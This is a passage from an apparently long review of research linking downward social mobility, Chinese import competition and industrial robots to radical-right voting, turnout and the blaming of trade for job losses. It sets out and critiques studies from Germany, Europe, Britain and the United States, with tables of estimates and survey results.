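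Most of the additional radical votes went to the right. A shortfall of 15.5 points was associated with 1.3 points more support for the AfD and 0.3 points more for Die Linke, though the Die Linke estimate was not distinguishable from zero. Among the mainstream parties, only those on the center-right lost a detectable amount of support.

The pattern holds mainly for men. Among women, the link between a shortfall and voting for the radical right was too weak to distinguish from zero, and the link with the radical left was almost exactly zero. Siedler found a similar difference between sons and daughters. Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that a shortfall may feel less like a loss to women because women as a group have advanced so much at work. They also concede that a father's job may be the wrong benchmark for a daughter. They used fathers because the panel has much less information on mothers'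 occupations, although their main results held among respondents with data on both parents' occupations.

Education and family background affect which radical party gains. The figures below come from the regression results in the online supplement to the article, where Kurer and van Staalduinen (2021) report separate estimates by group. They show the change in support, in percentage points, that goes with a shortfall of 15.5 points:

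| Group | AfD | Die Linke |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | +2.5 | −0.3 |
| Degree | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Father in a low-status job | +2.9 | −0.9 |
| Father in a middle-status job | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Father in a high-status job | +1.0 | +1.4 |

The contrast between low-status and high-status fathers is statistically significant for both parties, but the contrast between graduates and everyone else is not. Kurer and van Staalduinen therefore overstate their finding when they write that a degree strongly reduces the appeal of the radical right. Their explanation is still plausible. A machine operator's son who can't get a job as good as his father's may want the old economy back, and the radical right promises to restore it. A lawyer's daughter with a degree and a series of short contracts has less reason to want that, and a party that wants a different economic system may suit her better.

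These findings don't isolate the effect of automation. Kurer and van Staalduinen mention routine work in factories and back offices as a typical example of the jobs that have disappeared, but they don't measure why anyone fell short of their parents' position. Illness, a recession or a decision to become a musician would produce the same shortfall. The voters are also compared at only one point in time. A man who has always resented authority might do badly at work and vote for the AfD because of that resentment.

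### Falling from one class to another

In *Downward Class Mobility and Far-Right Party Support in Western Europe*, Gugushvili, Halikiopoulou and Vlandas (2025) studied the question without making a prediction. They used surveys of 65,193 people in twelve countries from 2002 to 2010 and sorted respondents and their parents into three classes: managers and professionals, an intermediate class, and the working class.

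Everyone who has fallen from the top class to the bottom one has professional parents and a working-class job, so an ordinary regression can't separate the effect of the fall from the effects of the two classes. Gugushvili and colleagues therefore use people who stayed in the class they were born into as a benchmark. In their sample, 2.6% of those who stayed in the top class voted for a far-right party, compared with 6.1% of those who stayed in the working class. If a fall had no effect of its own, the rate for people who had fallen should be between those figures. The model estimates where by giving a person's own class a weight of 0.58 and the parents' class 0.42, which implies a rate of roughly 0.58 × 6.1 + 0.42 × 2.6 = 4.6%. The actual rate was 6.9%, higher than for people who had been working class all their lives.

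In the full model, which holds education and other characteristics constant, a fall from top to bottom multiplied the odds of a far-right vote by 1.55. Smaller falls made no difference. Only 2.9% of the sample had fallen that far. Even if these people backed the far right at twice the average rate, they would make up less than 6% of its voters.

Both teams find that people who do worse than their origins would suggest are somewhat more likely to support the far right, but they disagree about which of these people are affected. Kurer and van Staalduinen find that the link to AfD support is strongest among the children of low-status fathers and weak among the children of high-status ones. Gugushvili and colleagues find an effect only among people who started at the top.

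Much of this disagreement probably comes from the class categories. A three-class scheme can't record a fall for anyone born into the lowest class, so the machine operator's son who ends up stacking shelves counts as not having moved. When Gugushvili and colleagues replaced the classes with the occupational index that Kurer and van Staalduinen used, smaller moves also mattered in the expected direction. The shared index makes the two papers easier to compare, but differences remain. Gugushvili and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in the effect of a fall. Their data also end in 2010, before the AfD existed, and leave out people who didn't vote, so they can't show whether a fall stops people from voting.

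The two teams also reach different conclusions about blame. In the German data, a shortfall was associated with more worry about immigration among people without a degree, but with hardly any more among graduates. Gugushvili and colleagues found that attitudes to immigrants and distrust of politicians predicted far-right voting, but that a fall had no clear effect on either. People who had fallen were less satisfied with their lives and felt less secure about their income, and the paper concludes that these feelings explain the effect of a fall on far-right voting. That conclusion is shaky, because neither feeling had a clear link to far-right voting after controlling for class and the fall itself.

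Smaller falls went with more far-right voting in countries where many people were moving up, and with less where many were moving down. Gugushvili and colleagues think that a fall hurts more when a person feels singled out. If so, a graduate who can't find a junior post because of AI while his friends all find one may be more likely to turn against the parties in power than one whose whole year is in the same position. However, the comparison covers only twelve countries, which also differ in many other ways.

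### Predicted status and actual expectations

Kurer and van Staalduinen's measure is open to an obvious objection because it uses the algorithm's prediction in place of respondents' own expectations, which nobody asked about. Status discordance is the algorithm's error, so its standard deviation is nearly the same as the algorithm's typical error of about 15 points on the index. The measure therefore treats anything that affects a person's status, but that a father's job and some school grades don't capture, as disappointment or success. For example, a judge's daughter who wanted to be a carpenter from the age of ten, and became one, would have a large shortfall on this measure but no reason to be disappointed.

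People's actual expectations can differ a good deal from what their parents achieved. *How Unexpected Success Shapes Attitudes* (Hvidkjær 2024, unpublished draft) uses a Danish survey that asked children born in 1954 how far they expected to get in school. The large majority expected to go further than their parents had. This is less of a problem for the German prediction than it looks, because that prediction is based on what people with similar fathers went on to achieve, rather than on the father's status alone, and so already includes some of the general rise.

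In the first of two checks, Kurer and van Staalduinen found that a shortfall of one standard deviation was associated with life satisfaction about 0.1 standard deviations lower. This link was somewhat stronger than the one between income and life satisfaction. That suggests people feel the gap, though poor health could cause both the shortfall and the lower satisfaction.

The second check is more direct. Since 2000, people who join the panel at 17 have been asked what job they hope to have. For 409 of them, Kurer and van Staalduinen could compare that hope with the job they held in 2018. The gap between hope and outcome correlated strongly with the gap between prediction and outcome. But both gaps include the same outcome, so they would tend to move together even if the predictions were unrelated to the hopes, because someone in a very poor job will usually be below both. Comparing the predictions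 with the hopes themselves would be a better test. The group was also young, at most about 35, and about a third had exactly the job they had named, probably because many were already training for it.

Another solution is to ask people how they think they have done. *Perceived Social Mobility and Populist Attitudes* (Liñeira and Rico, 2025) uses a 2015 survey in which 15,229 people in nine European countries compared their standard of living with their parents' at the same age. Those who felt much worse off scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on populist attitudes than those who felt much better off. Populist attitudes here mean the belief that politics pits ordinary people against a corrupt elite. The link was similar for women and men. It was stronger among the highly educated, which fits the idea of the frustrated graduate, but also among older people. Liñeira and Rico suggest it is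 weaker among the young because they still have time to catch up and grew up with less reason to expect constant progress. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, since people who think the elite has rigged the system may judge their own lives more harshly.

### A sudden drop in the UK Youth Poll

At 19, falling short of one's parents' position is still a prospect. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Extreme pessimists?* summarizes research by Mitrea, Mühlböck and Warmuth in which young European adults who expected to end up worse off than their parents, but had not yet done so, tended toward both the extreme left and the extreme right. *Prospects of Downward Mobility Cause Status Anxiety and Life Dissatisfaction* (2026) reports two surveys and two experiments, with 2,819 people in all, on the psychological effects of the same expectation.

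In Britain that expectation has recently become much more common. The John Smith Centre, a body at the University of Glasgow that encourages young people to enter public life, runs an annual survey of people aged 16 to 29. One question asks whether they expect to end up with a better life than their parents, a worse one or much the same. The University of Glasgow's *Poll reveals young people now expect to be poorer than their parents* (2026) gives the answers for both years:

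| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 63% | 36% |
| The same | 20% | 21% |
| Worse | 13% | 38% |
| Don't know | 4% | 6% |

According to its report *What Does Gen Z Think?* (2026), the polling firm Focaldata interviewed 2,051 people between 20 February and 1 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender, region, education and ethnicity. Chance alone would rarely move a percentage by more than about 2 points in a sample that size. Focaldata had polled the same age group the year before, according to the University of Glasgow's *Young people believe in democracy but fear for its future* (2025).

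A drop of 27 points in a year can't reflect how far young people have actually risen or fallen relative to their parents. Their parents' past hasn't changed, and most of them are years away from the job they will hold at 45. New people entering the age group can't explain most of the drop either. The range from 16 to 29 covers fourteen birth years, so about 7% of the group is replaced each year. Even if everyone who left had said "better" and nobody who arrived did, the share saying "better" would have fallen by only 7 points. The other 20 must come from people of the same generation answering differently, because their outlook changed or because something about the survey did. For example, an earlier question about rent can make people answer a later one about life in general more negatively. Two years of data aren't enough to tell whether the change is lasting or temporary.

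Automation is at most part of the explanation. The John Smith Centre's *UK Youth Poll 2026* attributes the fall mainly to housing, job insecurity and the cost of living, and describes a gap between generations across education and income levels. If household exposure to automation were the main cause, the fall should be steeper in more exposed households. AI does worry these young people. Given a list of eight possible threats from it, 55% ranked job losses in their top three and 26% ranked them first. But 53% also ranked help with learning among its top three benefits, and rankings don't measure how strongly people hold either view.

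The darker outlook did not bring a turn to the right, either. Between the two polls, the share of respondents who placed themselves on the right fell from 20% to 15%, while the share on the left rose from 17% to 22%. The share who agreed that they would prefer to live in a dictatorship fell from 27% to 17%.

Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that people born into a less mobile society may come to expect less of it, which could reduce disappointment later and let the present upheaval pass. A graduate who never expected to do as well as his father would still score −16 on their measure, because the algorithm's inputs include his father's job but not his own expectations. Their data can't show whether he would still vote like a disappointed man.

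## How import competition and robots changed voting

Kurer and van Staalduinen measured how far Germans had fallen short of the position predicted from their childhood, but couldn't tell why from their data. Economists and political scientists who study import competition and industrial robots start from the cause. They identify the places or people that one of these changes hit hardest, then compare their votes with everyone else's. Most of the voters were already adults when the jobs disappeared, so these studies offer only indirect evidence about the next generation.

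The best-studied case is a trade shock, a rapid rise in imports that removes jobs in particular industries and places. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. American makers of furniture, textiles and home electronics struggled to compete. The case is a useful comparison with automation because Chinese imports and robots both took work away from factory towns, yet voters reacted to them differently.

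### Chinese imports and American elections

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used a shift-share measure, the same kind of calculation used for Northtown's robot score. For each industry, they divided the growth in American imports from China between 2002 and 2010 by the size of that industry's American market in 1991. They then added up the results for each commuting zone, a group of neighboring counties that form one labor market, weighting each industry by its share of the zone's jobs. If 5% of a zone's jobs are in furniture and Chinese furniture imports grow by the equivalent of 14% of the American market, furniture adds 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points to the zone's exposure. The actual average exposure, across all industries, was 0.71 points.

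They also controlled for the share of local jobs in manufacturing, so they were in effect comparing a furniture town with an equally industrial town whose factories made goods that China exported little of. This matters because factory towns may differ politically from other places regardless of trade.

Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would help local factories. To remove that effect, Autor and colleagues used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, as an instrumental variable. If all of these countries start buying more Chinese furniture at the same time, the cause is probably in China.

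The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and statisticians usually treat a value of at least about 2, or at most about -2, as statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed place | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of cable news viewing, 2004–2012 | +5.2 points | 2.0 |
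| Campaign donations from left-leaning donors, 2002–2010 | +35% | 2.3 |
| Donations from moderate donors | +12% | 1.2 |
| Donations from right-leaning donors | +23% | 1.7 |
| Turnout of registered voters in House elections, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | 2.7 |
| Republican share of the House vote | −0.5 points | −0.2 |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat | +11.8 points | 2.0 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 points | 1.9 |
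| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 points | 1.9 |

Only the results for turnout and left-leaning donations clear the threshold comfortably. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems about right. No single result would convince a skeptic, but television ratings, donation records and election returns come from separate sources, and all show moderates losing ground or the right gaining it.

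Republicans won more seats without winning more votes. They seem to have gained support in competitive districts, where a few points decide the result, and lost some in safe Republican districts. The estimates for each group of districts are too imprecise to confirm this.

Growth in Chinese imports had mostly ended by 2008, and Fox News had made about four fifths of its audience gain by then, but the Republican advantage in House races appeared only in 2010. That year, the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, helped bring many new Republicans into Congress. Losing work may change what people watch fairly soon, but affect who wins elections only once a movement takes up their discontent. The financial crisis also came in between, and may have made the losses from trade harder to bear.

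### Opposite reactions to the same shock

The direction of the change depended on the racial and ethnic makeup of the exposed counties. Autor and colleagues divided counties by whether non-Hispanic whites were a majority of voting-age residents in 2000. In majority-white counties, exposure to Chinese imports made a conservative Republican more likely to win the House seat. In the other counties, it helped liberal Democrats, whose chance of winning rose by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016, while moderate Democrats' chance fell by 21.1 points.

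Republicans made a net gain nationally because majority-white counties accounted for about 86% of the country's districts, and because a seat stays with the same party when a liberal Democrat replaces a moderate one.

Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a false positive. The gain for conservative Republicans in majority-white counties is the better-known result, but it never quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the gain for liberal Democrats in other counties easily does.

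If the split is real, it is a problem for the fifth premise, that the change is common enough to mark a generation. Lost factory work could affect many young people but push them toward opposite parties, depending on where they live and whom they identify with, so the national average of their votes might barely change.

### Democracy and immigration in Europe

Votes reveal little about what people think, so surveys are a useful supplement. In *The Economic Determinants of the “Cultural Backlash”*, Colantone and Stanig (2018) matched surveys from fifteen Western European countries between 1988 and 2008 to the recent growth of Chinese imports in each respondent's region. They used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for that growth.

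People in more exposed regions were less supportive of democracy and more willing to accept a strong leader who doesn't have to answer to parliament or elections. The differences were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered support for democracy by about 0.18 points on a combined scale that spans six points. The same increase made views of immigrants' effect on national culture more negative by between 0.09 and 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The lower figure, which adjusts for earlier attitudes in the region, is only weakly significant.

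Exposure had no detectable effect on whether people thought immigration harmed the economy. That fits poorly with Siedler's explanation for his German results, that young people turn against foreigners because they conclude there aren't enough jobs. Colantone and Stanig's respondents seem to have worried more about culture than about competition for work. But the two studies cover different people and different losses, and a teenager with an unemployed father may reason differently from an average adult in a region that imports more.

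Import competition had no effect on which qualities survey respondents thought children should learn, such as obedience, imagination, good manners or independence. Psychologists use these answers as a sign of an authoritarian personality. If economic losses made children more authoritarian through a stricter upbringing, one would expect at least some change in the answers. However, the question went to adults in general and was about ideals rather than what parents did.

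These findings also affect how researchers should separate economic causes of radical-right voting from cultural ones. Researchers often put job insecurity and attitudes to immigration into one regression to see which predicts the vote. Colantone and Stanig object that this can hide an economic cause. If imports make voters more hostile to immigration, and that hostility leads them to vote for the radical right, then controlling for hostility removes part of the effect of imports. The economic measure may then look irrelevant even though imports caused the hostility.

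### Whether the job losses were large enough

*You Autor Know* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, argues that these losses were too small to cause a populist backlash on their own. It compares two hypothetical commuting zones, each with 200,000 people of working age, of whom 20,000 work in factories. One is at the 90th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports and the other at the 10th. Based on estimates that Autor, Dorn and Hanson published in 2013, the more exposed zone would have about 2,700 fewer factory workers than the other by 2007, or 14 for every 1,000 people of working age.

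Even that figure may be too high. AEI lists several later studies with smaller estimates. Jakubik and Stolzenburg, for example, counted only the part of each import's value that was added in China, since a phone assembled there may contain American components. That reduced the estimated job losses by 55%. Bloom and colleagues found that gains outside manufacturing more than made up for the factory jobs lost in exposed places.

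A month later, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) published *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay for a general audience that in effect answers the AEI article without mentioning it. They accept that the loss of 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 was modest for a country the size of the United States, but the losses were highly concentrated. Each standard deviation of exposure removed about one in seven local manufacturing jobs by 2019, and more than a third of manufacturing workers faced a shock at least that large.

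The two sides are closer than they appear, because AEI's 2,700 lost jobs out of 20,000 are also roughly one in seven. They differ on whether to divide the job losses by everyone of working age or by the people who did that kind of work. The second figure is probably more useful for understanding politics, because factory workers have families and neighbors, and a closure in a small town also affects the shops and the school.

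The political effects are also small, which makes the job losses a more plausible cause, because a one-point difference in the presidential vote doesn't require most of a town to have lost work. Small differences can still decide close elections. In a companion note to their 2020 paper, Autor and colleagues calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and with them the presidency.

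Smaller estimates of job loss wouldn't necessarily reduce the estimated effect on voting, because the election research relates votes directly to imports, not to jobs lost. If each million dollars of imports eliminated fewer jobs than economists first thought, each lost job was associated with a larger political change. An error in the measure of import exposure would be more serious, because it would also affect the voting results.

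AEI's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that comparing places shows how much worse exposed zones did than unexposed ones but misses any effect common to the whole country. For instance, cheap Chinese parts might have helped factories everywhere. Similarly, if Chinese imports made the whole country more nationalist, or less, a comparison of votes between counties would miss it. The calculation for 2016 assumes that imports had no such national effect and influenced the election only by moving local votes toward the Republicans.

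The evidence therefore suggests that exposed places moved in a different political direction from otherwise similar ones, but it does not show that imports explain the rise of populism nationwide. Autor and colleagues say it would be unwarranted to call Chinese imports the original cause of American polarization. They also suggest that trade had such a visible political effect because it affected so few places, whereas new technology has changed work for professionals in wealthy cities as well as for people in factory towns.

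### Robots and the jobs people would once have had

A measure of exposure to robots based on a person's current job misses anyone whom automation has already pushed into other work. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore use the job each person would probably have had before the robots came.

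Their measure combines the estimated probability that a person would have worked in each occupation in the earlier labor market, a score for how easily machines could do the work in each occupation, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots in a given year. In a 2019 working paper, Anelli and colleagues based the probabilities on a person's age, gender and education and on the jobs that people in the region used to do.

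As a simplified example, suppose there are only three kinds of work, with automation scores of 0.8 for car assembly, 0.4 for driving and 0.1 for shop work. A 24-year-old man in Northtown left school at 18 and now works in a shop. Before the robots arrived, 40% of local men with his age and schooling assembled cars, 30% drove and 30% worked in shops. His vulnerability is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.47, although his current job scores only 0.1. In Southtown, where 10% of similar men assembled cars, 40% drove and 50% worked in shops, he would score 0.29. If the country then adds 2 robots per thousand workers, the two scores become 0.94 and 0.58.

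This is a large improvement for studying young people. The young man in the shop counts as exposed because an earlier generation of men like him worked at the plant. But the score describes a type of person, so a man of the same age and schooling who did get a job at the plant has the same score. The score also doesn't take into account the jobs of a person's own parents. Like the regional robot counts, it doesn't capture the business graduate whose junior job was replaced by software.

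The 2021 article covers thirteen Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People more exposed to robots supported the radical right more, even after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and the effects of globalization. If Colantone and Stanig's argument about trade also applies here, these controls may remove part of the effect, which makes this a demanding test. In the 2019 working paper, which covered fourteen countries, exposed people were "substantially more likely" to vote for radical-right parties. They were also less satisfied with the government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

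Left-wing parties gained nothing from this, even though they usually promise to compensate people who lose out. Mainstream left parties may even have lost votes. One reason the working paper suggests is that automation shrinks the workforce that unions organize, weakening the main link between factory workers and the left.

Automation had a different effect in the United States in the decades after the Second World War. In *From Automation to the Ballot Box*, a 2025 conference paper, Allardice finds that greater exposure to automation in that period increased support for incumbents and for the left. Allardice tests whether the difference comes from what the parties offered, the supply of new jobs or higher trust in politics. Each of these could also affect how people respond to the next wave of automation, so the European results are a poor guide to which party would benefit from it.

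### Why robots lowered turnout and imports did not

In the United States, exposure to robots also lowered voter turnout. Chugunova and colleagues compared counties over two periods, 2000 to 2008 and 2008 to 2016, and estimated the effects of robots and Chinese imports side by side. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced average yearly household income by $571 per adult, while the same increase in exposure to Chinese imports reduced it by $762. If lost income explained the drop in turnout, imports should have lowered turnout at least as much as robots did.

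An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure, about half a robot per thousand workers, lowered turnout by roughly half a percentage point. Import competition had no detectable effect on turnout in presidential elections, but turnout in House elections may have risen where imports grew most. That possible rise is consistent with the higher turnout that Autor and colleagues found in exposed congressional districts.

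Half a point is a small change in any one county, but Chugunova and colleagues estimate that robots reduced the national vote count by about a million over each eight-year period, or about 13 voters for every additional robot. Earlier research estimated that each robot eliminated about six jobs, so many of the people who stopped voting can't have been workers displaced by robots. They might be spouses, grown children or people who never got a job at the plant, but it's impossible to tell which from county totals.

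To study individuals, the researchers used the American General Social Survey. Their exposure score resembles the European one but also includes family background. They used interviews from the 1980s to predict people's occupations from their age, gender and education, the region where they lived at 16, and their father's occupation and education. They then applied those predictions to people aged 18 to 65 interviewed between 2000 and 2016. A person one standard deviation more exposed to robots was about 12 percentage points less likely to have voted in the last presidential election. On average, 71% said they had voted.

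This measure comes closer to household exposure than any other in this research, but it may also capture class background. The analysis already controls for a person's own age, gender and schooling, so the remaining differences in score come largely from the father's job and education and the region where the person grew up. The children of manual workers may have voted less than other people long before robots. If so, the 12 points partly reflect class background, and the survey results can't separate it from automation.

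The county results are more convincing because they use robot adoption in five European countries as an instrument and follow changes over time. To find out why robots and imports had different effects, Chugunova and colleagues began with a simple model in which the value of voting is B + D. B is the benefit a person expects if their preferred candidate wins, and D is the satisfaction of expressing a view. B shrinks if the person thinks no government can solve the problem, however serious it is.

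They tested this in early 2021 with an online experiment on 835 Americans. Each person read a short newspaper article about layoffs at a factory. The article blamed new labor-saving technology, foreign competition or a reorganization by management, and chance determined which version a person saw. These were some of the answers:

| Answer | Technology | Trade | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 49.5% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
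| The federal government could have prevented them | 6% | 21% | 3% |
| The government should do nothing | 9% | 5% | 11% |

People considered the three kinds of layoff equally harmful, but they were more fatalistic about automation. They were also more likely to recommend that workers who lost their jobs to technology retrain for another occupation, which puts the burden of adjusting on the worker. Even so, people in the technology group agreed somewhat more strongly than those in the trade group that politicians pay too little attention to the problem.

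The claim that these beliefs keep people home on election day is an inference. Respondents in all three groups rated voting as very important, averaging 6.3 on a seven-point scale, and reading about automation didn't lower that rating. Other explanations are also possible. Presidential campaigns ran fewer and cheaper television advertisements in places with more robots, which might have lowered turnout or been a response to low turnout. Voters may also find it easier to blame another country than a machine.

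Fatalism would still help explain why robots seem to have affected voting differently in the United States and Western Europe. An American who believed neither major party could do anything about robots could easily abstain. Most Western European voters also had a radical-right party on the ballot, so those who had lost faith in the main parties could vote for it instead. Kurer and van Staalduinen found both reactions in Germany, where people who had fallen short of their expected position were more likely to abstain and more likely to vote for the AfD.

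Despite this fatalism, governments may have more room to help people after automation than after a trade shock. Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition led entire industrial districts to decline, whereas the firms that adopt robots are successful, and their profits could in principle pay for redistribution and for rebuilding regional economies. That would be compensation, a policy that supports the people a technology harms without slowing the technology.

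Differences in turnout could also steer policy the wrong way. If people who worry about imports vote and people who have lost work to robots don't, politicians have more reason to restrict trade than to deal with automation. Chugunova and colleagues point out that tariffs might make the problem worse, since a manufacturer that can no longer buy cheap parts abroad has more reason to buy robots.

### The children in exposed places

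Children in the places that Chinese imports hit hardest became more likely to live in poor, single-parent households, according to the 2025 essay by Autor and colleagues. Their job prospects also worsened, because factories shrank mainly by hiring fewer young workers. This drop in hiring accounts for 56% of the decline in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2019. Most people already working in manufacturing stayed there until they retired, though their earnings grew more slowly. German factories adjusted to robots in much the same way.

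Total employment in these places recovered after 2010, but other people took many of the new jobs. They were disproportionately young, female, college-educated, Hispanic or foreign-born, and they mostly went into lower-paid work in shops, restaurants, schools and health care. Fewer young, US-born white people started work in these places.

It is hard to infer the next generation's views from county votes because the electorate changes over time. Between 2000 and 2016, some voters in a furniture town died or moved away, while others arrived or came of age. If younger, more liberal residents leave, a county's vote can shift to the right without anyone changing their mind.

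A girl who was eight when Chinese competition closed her mother's factory in 2002 would have been 22 at the 2016 presidential election. If she still lived in the town, her vote would have been combined with her mother's and everyone else's in the county total. If she had left for college and registered in a city with little exposure to imports, the comparison between counties would have counted her as someone the imports had never affected.

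Breaking the results down by age would help only a little. Autor and colleagues broke down television viewing by age and race and found that Fox News gained viewers in most groups, with larger gains among whites. But their youngest age group was households headed by someone aged 18 to 34, which puts a 33-year-old who lost a factory job together with a 20-year-old who grew up in the aftermath. In the survey experiment, people of different ages responded similarly to the articles, but the participants were 36 on average and almost none were students.

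Researchers also cannot assume that children react as their parents do. When casino payments raised family incomes in North Carolina, Akee and colleagues found that the parents' voting did not change, but children from the poorer families voted more once they grew up. The reverse could have happened in towns that lost work to imports. Adults there could have kept voting, perhaps because they were angry at a foreign competitor, while poverty at home made their children less likely to vote once they grew up. Turnout for the whole county would then have looked stable for years.

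The adults can also compare the plant with how they remember it before it closed or automated. A child born after the robots arrived may never think of them as having taken work away. Neither the American election research nor the European surveys measured support for restricting or taxing robots, so even for adults the evidence covers only parties, turnout, democracy and immigration. The experiment included a tax on labor-saving technology among the possible responses to the layoffs, but it measured what adults chose after reading one article, not beliefs formed by growing up in a town that had lost its factory.

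## Why people who lose work to machines often blame something else

Chugunova and colleagues told participants in their experiment why a factory had laid off its workers. Real families usually have to work out the cause themselves, and they may get it wrong. The third premise, that the political change is directed at technology, depends on what they conclude. A welder who was replaced by a robot but thinks his job moved to Mexico has no particular reason to turn against robots.

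### What it takes to blame a machine

To blame anyone for automation, a person has to notice a loss, identify automation as its cause, decide who is responsible and believe that something could be done about it. Each of these steps is easier when a factory moves abroad than when machines replace workers.

A company that moves a car plant to Mexico has to announce it, and the plant closes on a particular day. A company that automates may instead add robots one production line at a time over ten years, while replacing fewer of the workers who retire. The main losers may be school leavers who would once have found work there, and it is hard for them to notice a job offer they never received.

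The cause is also easier to see when the cars a plant used to build start arriving from Mexico. At the welder's plant, the robots might have arrived along with a new model, a new manager and a fall in orders, so he can only guess which of these closed his line. Gallego and Kurer add that watching a machine do your work can hurt your self-esteem, which makes foreign competition a more comfortable explanation.

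A welder who blames his job loss on production moving abroad can be angry at another country or at the politicians who signed a trade agreement. If he blames robots, he could be angry at their owner or their maker, but the owner still employs his friends, and he may never have heard of the maker. A tariff is also easy to explain as a remedy, whether or not it would work. Gallego and Kurer point out that continuous retraining, the usual answer to automation, is costly and unappealing to the people who would have to do it.

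Politicians also influence which explanation people hear. Gallego and Kurer distinguish misattribution, in which people themselves settle on the wrong cause, from diversion, in which politicians steer them toward it. Donald Trump's tweets suggest how one-sided politicians' explanations can be. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) reports that by April 2020 he had mentioned trade or tariffs in at least 528 tweets and automation, robots or technology in 29.

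People who blame trade are sometimes right. Chinese imports eliminated jobs in furniture towns, and a company may buy robots to compete with cheap imports. To show misattribution, a researcher has to find people who blame trade for job losses it didn't cause.

### Workers whose jobs are at risk

Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame*, looked for such people in the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters' opinions. Wu gave each respondent Frey and Osborne's automation score, based on how they described their work. The score runs from 0 for a job that computers can't do to 1 for a job they could take over entirely. The analysis held constant each person's education, income, party, nationalism, hostility to other ethnic groups, imports in their industry and the number of immigrants in their district.

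Going from an automation risk score of 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a more restrictive answer on immigration by about 1.6, and the odds of stronger opposition to free trade agreements by about 1.4. Automation risk had no detectable link with views on outsourcing, perhaps because 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

Wu then repeated the analysis for people such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, whose work imports can hardly replace. Those at higher risk of automation were still more opposed to trade and immigration, by about as much as before. This is the best evidence in the paper for misattribution, but it isn't conclusive, because the survey didn't ask what respondents thought was threatening their jobs. A server might oppose imports because a factory closure would empty the restaurant, without having thought about automation.

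By contrast, people who had been through automation and kept working favored trade agreements more than other workers did, possibly because automation had made their employers more competitive. Among people without a job, including those who had left the labor force, those whose former occupation was highly automated were more opposed to both trade and immigration. Wu could not tell whether machines had displaced them.

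When the survey asked respondents to name the most important problem facing the country, only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Automation risk also didn't predict support for government spending on science and technology. But support for such spending is a poor measure of attitudes toward technology, because a cashier might want both public money for her son's computer science course and a tax on self-checkout machines.

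### Changing the cause of the same layoff

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by keeping the loss the same and changing only its cause. Rodrik and Di Tella (2019), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, analyzed answers from 5,685 Americans who read a short news story in mid-2018. In most versions, a garment plant was about to close for one of several reasons, putting 900 jobs at risk. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no mention of job losses. Everyone then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports.

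| Cause of the closure | Share choosing import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 9% |
| Bad management | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Falling demand | 15% |
| Production moves to France | 23% |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 29% |

The stories about France and Cambodia differed only in the name of the country, yet that change added 6 percentage points to support for import restrictions. Party loyalty mattered even more. Stories about production moving abroad raised that support by 33 points among Trump supporters and by 9 points among Clinton supporters.

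A story about garment workers losing their jobs to new technology raised support for import restrictions by 5 points, although it didn't blame imports. Respondents can't have mistaken the cause, because they had just read it, but they picked a remedy that didn't match it. However, the list contained no option to limit technology, so anyone who wanted to slow automation had to choose something else. A tariff on foreign clothes might also have seemed a reasonable way to help garment workers, whatever the cause of their job losses.

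Bad management was the only cause that significantly raised support for financial help. Rodrik and Di Tella suggest that people don't want to reward incompetent managers with a tariff, which would help the company as well as its workers. Respondents evidently cared about both who was at fault and how many people were out of work.

Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, ran two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and concluded that as of 2018 American public discourse blamed the loss of factory jobs mainly on trade. Whether people blamed a loss on trade or automation changed their support for international trade, how upset they were and whether they believed tariffs could bring factory jobs back. Even a single job loss caused by trade strengthened white Americans' sense of national superiority.

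The political scientist Baobao Zhang found in three studies that telling people about automation didn't make them less hostile to trade, though it should have if they blamed trade out of ignorance. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), learning about automation neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for preparing workers for future disruption. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that anti-immigration and anti-trade views persisted even when people saw evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs.

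Zhang and Mutz gave people different kinds of information, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether the explanation for job loss matters. Mutz varied the stated cause of a job loss, while Zhang warned people about losses that automation might bring. People can accept that warning and still believe that trade destroyed the jobs already lost. Many people may also oppose trade and immigration for reasons unrelated to jobs, in which case facts about robots wouldn't change their minds.

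### Knowing the cause but preferring another remedy

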